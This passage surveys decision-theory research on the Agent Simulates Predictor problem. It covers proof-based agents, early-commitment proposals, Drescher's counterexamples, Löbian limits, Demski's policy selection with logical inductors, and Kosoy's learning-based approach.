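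Slepnev replied to Leong that ASP didn't seem fair in spirit. He had by then defined three classes of fair problems, all basically equivalent: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic, which is the logic of what a formal system can prove. ASP doesn't translate into any of them. He had not managed to define a fair class of ordinary programs without oracles, and considered this an open question. The LPP-like problems don't resolve it, since an agent that searches exhaustively fails on most of the LPPs.

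Jessica Taylor suggested considering a long series of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor both know the outcomes of all earlier ones. If the predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, it will eventually learn how the agent behaves, whatever the agent's code looks like. Only the agent's policy then matters, which makes the series look fair. This does not help an agent that meets the predictor only once, because the predictor has no record to learn from.

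### Deciding before simulating the predictor

Slepnev didn't think he had solved ASP. He was surprised that a problem as trivial-looking as LPP had led to so many new ideas, and he suspected that harder ones like ASP would lead to more.

His agent from LPP can do only part of what ASP requires. Suppose the ASP predictor fills the box if and only if it finds a PA proof, up to length N, that the agent one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes quickly, a complete record of its run is short enough for the predictor to find, so the agent can prove that quick one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But the agent must also prove what two-boxing pays. To do that, it must show that the predictor won't find a false proof that it one-boxes, which means showing that PA has no contradictions up to a certain length. PA can't prove its own consistency in general, and its proofs of consistency up to particular lengths are themselves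 long. This problem doesn't arise in LPP, because running a program can't give a false result.

The idea of winning ASP with a quick decision came from Nesov. Slepnev reported Nesov's suggestion that the agent might choose to decide early, using a small fraction of its resources, instead of simulating the predictor, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. Slepnev didn't know how to formalize this in general, but he thought it might one day lead to a nice solution.

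Nesov made an attempt in March 2012, less than two weeks before Slepnev posted LPP. His predictor looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes and otherwise predicts two-boxing. His agent has an additional diagonal rule, this time aimed at the predictor. If the agent finds, during the first M steps of its reasoning, that the predictor predicts one-boxing, it two-boxes. A sound predictor can't predict one-boxing for an agent that will two-box, so the agent never finds this during those M steps. It therefore has to weigh its options while it still doesn't know the prediction. Nesov hoped that the rule would also keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyze.

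A reader objected that if the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent can prove it by running the predictor, and the new rule doesn't remove that proof. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it gets that far, because it soon finds a proof of how the prediction depends on its choice, and M is tiny compared with what the agent could do if it kept going. The reader didn't understand this answer, and neither did Slepnev when the reader asked him.

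Another participant wanted the agent to search the world program for calculations that provably give the same result as its own. If the prediction was one of them, the agent could treat it as changing with its choice, and one-boxing would give the higher payoff. Slepnev replied that he had once proposed something equivalent, in which the agent looks for a function h such that the payoff provably equals h(A()), then picks the action that maximizes h. But many functions meet this condition. If the agent finds the constant function h = 1,000 first, it concludes that its choice makes no difference. It may then two-box, which makes the payoff $1,000 and the function correct.

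## The 2016 proposal to commit early, and its limits

In April 2016, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical research on decision theory and related subjects, proposed an algorithm that decides early in ASP and does the rest of its computation afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed the post in its May newsletter as *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem* (MIRI, 2016). The author was probably Alex Mennen, not Slepnev.

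### Committing first and calculating afterwards

The author outlined the mechanism in replies to readers. The agent thinks for a while, commits to one-boxing, and only then finishes simulating the predictor. The predictor can simulate the agent up to the moment of commitment. It can't follow the long calculation after that, but it can prove that the agent will one-box whatever the calculation shows, so it fills the box. By the time the agent learns that the box is full, it is too late to take the other one as well.

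This is close to what Nesov suggested in 2012, but the new algorithm doesn't rely only on proofs. One component assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has neither proved nor disproved. The agent then compares its expected payoff given each action, so it can act before it knows what is in the box.

One reader doubted that the algorithm would always one-box. Suppose the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent, and the agent thinks those axioms are probably consistent. The agent expects to one-box and expects the predictor to prove this. It must then work out what two-boxing would pay. The predictor might have foreseen the two-boxing and left the box empty, or two-boxing might mean that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that the agent one-boxes, so in that case the box would be full and two-boxing would pay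 $1,001,000.

With the usual payoffs, an agent that is sure of getting $1,000,000 from one-boxing will prefer to two-box if it gives the second explanation a probability above 99.9%. Only the ratio between the probabilities of the two explanations matters, so the agent can reach this threshold even if it considers both very unlikely. For example, it will take both boxes if it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it two-boxes because the axioms are inconsistent, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance that it two-boxes and the predictor foresees it.

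The author had no proof that the algorithm avoids this problem, and came to think it was more serious than it had first seemed. The algorithm would behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, which would be terrible in problems with a series of decisions, where an agent has to rely on what it will do later. The author wanted to replace the conditional expectations with something closer to a true counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify one.

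### Drescher's two counterexamples

Drescher responded to the 2016 post with two versions of ASP in which the agent can't simply stop before it has simulated the predictor.

In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". The author answered that the agent could still commit to one-boxing first and complete the simulation afterwards. Drescher then specified that each possible output is a candidate simulation followed by a choice of boxes. To prove that an output pays more than zero, the agent has to prove that the simulation in it is correct. Until then, the agent doesn't know that any of its actions is worth anything, so it has no reason to commit to one.

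The author agreed that this would require changing the algorithm but did not find that alarming, since the algorithm was meant to be a simple one that behaves correctly for good reasons, not a final version. The modified agent would look for ways to split its output into parts and consider choosing each part separately. In Drescher's example, it could settle on the words "one box" and leave the simulation for later, but it would have to settle on them early enough for the predictor to follow. The agent would need a heuristic for choosing which splits to consider and how much computing power to spend on each, and it would use the split with the highest expected payoff.

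The proposal also has a problem with self-trust. Choosing "one box" first is worth a million dollars only if the agent then produces a correct simulation, so the agent may need to prove that its own later reasoning is reliable, which proof systems generally can't do. The author suggested handing the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. This seems workable, because a routine that steps through the predictor's code one instruction at a time is much simpler than an agent deciding what to do. The heuristic for splitting the output is vaguer than this suggestion.

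Drescher's second version is harder. The rules of the problem are encrypted, and the key is the complete simulation of the predictor, written in some standard form. The agent knows only that decrypting the text will reveal the rules. By the time it learns that there are two boxes and a predictor, it has already worked out what the predictor does, so it can't commit to one-boxing beforehand.

The author first suggested that the agent could use the simulation to understand the problem but not to model the predictor. The predictor would also need a shortcut, since it can't simulate the agent while the agent simulates it in full. If the predictor could verify or assume that the agent would get the simulation right, it could skip that stage and simulate only what the agent does with the decrypted rules.

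Drescher asked what principle would tell a UDT agent to set aside conclusions it had already reached. The author had no good answer. Telling the agent to ignore the simulation in this one problem would work, but Slepnev had wanted to avoid such special instructions since 2010. UDT does not condition on observations. An agent that also did not condition on some results of its own calculations would be *logically updateless*, but nobody had a satisfactory theory of how it would decide which results to ignore.

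### Early enough to predict, late enough to verify

Committing early also requires deciding when the agent should stop. A participant in a later discussion of agents that deliberately make themselves predictable explained why this decision is especially hard for an agent that relies on proofs.

In this participant's version of ASP, the agent reasons in PA and the predictor reasons in PA+Con(PA), which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The predictor has time T₁ and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent has a much longer time, T₂.

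An agent that always stopped at some time T₀, far below T₁, would do well here. It could reason that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find a proof of this, because a record of the agent's short run is one, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It wouldn't need to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound. Slepnev's agent for the limited predictor problem waits until it has a payoff for every action, but this one takes the action with the best payoff it has proved so far. It would find no proof of a higher payoff than $1,000,000, so it would one-box.

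But such an agent would stop early in every problem, including those where more thought would help. A better agent would work out that it should stop early in this one. It would have to reason that the predictor can prove what it does if it one-boxes now but not if it waits, and that waiting can then earn it only the small amount in the visible box. The argument works only if two conditions hold at the same point in the agent's search:

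- It is early enough that the agent can prove that the predictor would be able to follow an immediate decision.
- It is late enough that the agent can check that the predictor won't reach any false conclusions in time T₁. Otherwise the agent can't rule out that the predictor will wrongly expect one-boxing, which would let it collect both amounts.

The participant thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if PA has a short proof that a statement is true whenever PA can prove it within some length limit, then PA also has a fairly short proof of the statement itself.

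Suppose the agent has a short PA proof of "if the predictor proves that I one-box, then I one-box". The predictor's system can prove everything that PA can, so PA can also prove the same implication about its own proofs up to the predictor's limit. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, PA then has a fairly short proof that the agent one-boxes. If the agent uses the diagonal rule and finds this proof before it chooses, it will take both boxes, and PA will have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent can't have the short proof it needs.

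The agent could instead check every proof that the predictor has time to find. But this takes longer than T₁, and by then the predictor can no longer follow the agent's computation.

Another participant in that discussion described a more general cost of the diagonal rule. The rule breaks the connection between the agent and anything that could predict it. This helps in matching pennies, where a player loses if the opponent guesses their move, but hurts in ASP or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent benefits if others can predict it by a short argument. This participant wanted an agent that predictably chooses which of these connections to keep. The first participant agreed and argued for making the choice early, because the agent can then still decide to wait, whereas after waiting it can't go back and act sooner.

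The problem is that an agent needs to know what would happen if it were predictable, and the diagonal rule was meant to keep such estimates reliable. The only suggestion was to apply the rule again at the higher level, where the agent chooses how predictable to be. The participant who suggested this expected versions of the same problems to recur there.

### Choosing a policy from an early state

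This may be easier for logical inductors, which don't need to prove that a predictor is sound before trusting it. A logical inductor works like a market in which programs bet on mathematical statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and programs that bet badly lose their money. After seeing enough of a stronger proof system's theorems, the inductor can come to trust that system to a limited extent. So there is quite likely a period when it already expects the predictor to be right but hasn't yet worked out the prediction.

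Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, used this to build an agent. Let Pₙ be the state of the inductor at stage n, when the agent must act. The agent first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), for example log₂ n, which is about 30 when n is one billion. It uses the probabilities at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later state Pₙ as input and returns an action. Then it runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action the policy returns.

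Writing m for f(n), the chosen policy is the p that maximizes

Eₘ( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ),

where U is the payoff and Eₘ is the expected value according to the early state. The variable x stands in for n because n may be too large for the early market to have sensible prices for statements about it. The agent therefore asks how p would do at whatever stage x has m as its early stage. Occasionally it picks a policy pseudorandomly, so that it keeps learning what the alternatives pay.

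LaVictoire's cases in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* treat computing power and strong axioms as separate advantages. With logical inductors, the only such advantage is running longer. Demski's predictor is an inductor that runs only to stage g(n), where g(n) is less than n. When g(n) is small enough, the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn the prediction. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can simulate the choice of policy and respond to it.

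The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent should always one-box. If the predictor puts in the full million whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent should one-box with a probability just over 95%. The agent then gets the million every time and the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050.

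In the early state, the agent knows so little that it treats the prediction as depending on its policy. In the late state, it may know what is in the box, but it only uses that information as input to the policy it has already chosen. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the area, thought this sounded very close to Dai's UDT2. Demski replied that his version had a precise definition, which UDT2 lacked, and that it was mostly rather than completely updateless, with f setting the degree.

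### How early is early enough

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problem. It works only if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact it would do better to ignore, and Demski had no principled way to find that point. A slower-growing f lets the agent handle weaker predictors, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. His results describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they give little evidence about whether a particular agent will choose well.

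Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski said the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for recognizing such problems, let alone choosing a response.

Years later Richard Ngo suggested adding another level, so that an even earlier state, at stage f(f(n)), would decide how to use the state at f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra levels protect better against learning too much, but also leave more to a very early state that makes silly decisions. He considered the general problem unsolvable because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has thought about the matter at length, and so learned the information, or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

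Some information arrives too early for any choice of f to help. In another of Demski's examples, a creator reads an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It can handle this like ASP if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, but not if it already knows this from its initial axioms or sensory data. Drescher's encrypted problem is awkward for a different reason. In an early state, the agent can't read the rules, so it would have to choose a policy for all the rules it might face, using very rough guesses about which were likely.

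Choosing a policy early also doesn't rule out every bad argument based on Löb's theorem. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying off a bridge and 10 for crossing it safely. If the agent crosses while picking policies at random, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose that when the agent chooses its policy, it has a proof that crossing gives 0. It will then choose not to cross, so it can cross only if it is picking at random. In that case the troll destroys the bridge, and crossing gives 0. The agent has shown that if there is a proof that crossing gives 0, then crossing gives 0. By Löb's theorem it concludes that crossing gives 0, and it stays off the bridge except when it is picking at random.

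A slower f only delays the point at which the agent finds this argument. Demski offered the argument as a proof sketch he hadn't checked in detail, and Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano suggested looking at a market in which a trader who strongly favored crossing started with 90% of the money. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt as soon as the market proved that crossing was bad, at least if prices jump to 100% when a statement is proved, but he agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

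### Learning to be predictable

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, treated ASP as a problem the agent faces many times. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, an agent more powerful than the predictor can learn how the predictor works. It discovers that one-boxing for long enough leads the predictor to fill the box, so it settles on one-boxing.

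Demski objected that this depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose each choice affects only the next box. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 next time, so an agent that values the next round at less than a thousandth of this one will two-box. It might still wish it were an agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy replied that two-boxing is right for an agent with those preferences, because the first round matters most to it and its choice there can't change the first prediction. The agent would commit to one-boxing if it could do so in a way the predictor could see.

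Demski then changed the example so that the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and time to think before the first round. The predictor can learn by thinking through similar cases, so its first prediction may be right. A predictable one-boxer would then earn more even in the first round, and impatience would no longer justify two-boxing. Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and reliable from the start, since a stronger agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but would have no reason to.

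She also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable before having any experience with it. Demski proposed that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practicing on smaller, randomly chosen problems, trying only to maximize its score in each. It could learn that deciding early leads to a higher score in some of them. It might learn this too late for the real problem, in which case two-boxing would probably be its best option.

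Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a version in her own framework, in which an agent can choose to run programs as well as act. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run. If the simulation fails, the predictor can assume two-boxing. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the box will be full if it avoids programs the predictor can't run and one-boxes. The agent converges to this result, which is the best available as long as there is no way to exploit the predictor. For this to work, the agent must initially consider it possible that running a program affects the outside world, even if nothing uses the program's output.

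This agent doesn't need to prove that the predictor is sound, so it avoids the timing problem of an agent that reasons in PA. It learns from experience that thinking too much leaves it worse off. About thirteen years after Slepnev's 2010 list of open problems, Kosoy returned to ASP and gave a similar answer using infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning in environments too complex for the agent to model fully. In her answer, an agent with a weak core and access to more computing power can learn to leave the extra power unused. The core must still be weak enough for the predictor to analyze. She thought this requirement was unavoidable because a predictor can only be so weak and still count as one.

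Someone asked Kosoy why she concentrated on repeated games, when the attraction of theories like UDT is that they one-box even in a single encounter. She answered that an agent must be able to gather evidence, and that repeating the problem is the simplest way to allow this. She hoped to extend the approach to single encounters by letting the agent learn from thought experiments before it acts. The difficult case was an agent that meets another program only once, can read its source code, and must learn from encounters with other programs what such code means. Kosoy believed a solution existed but had only vague ideas about it.
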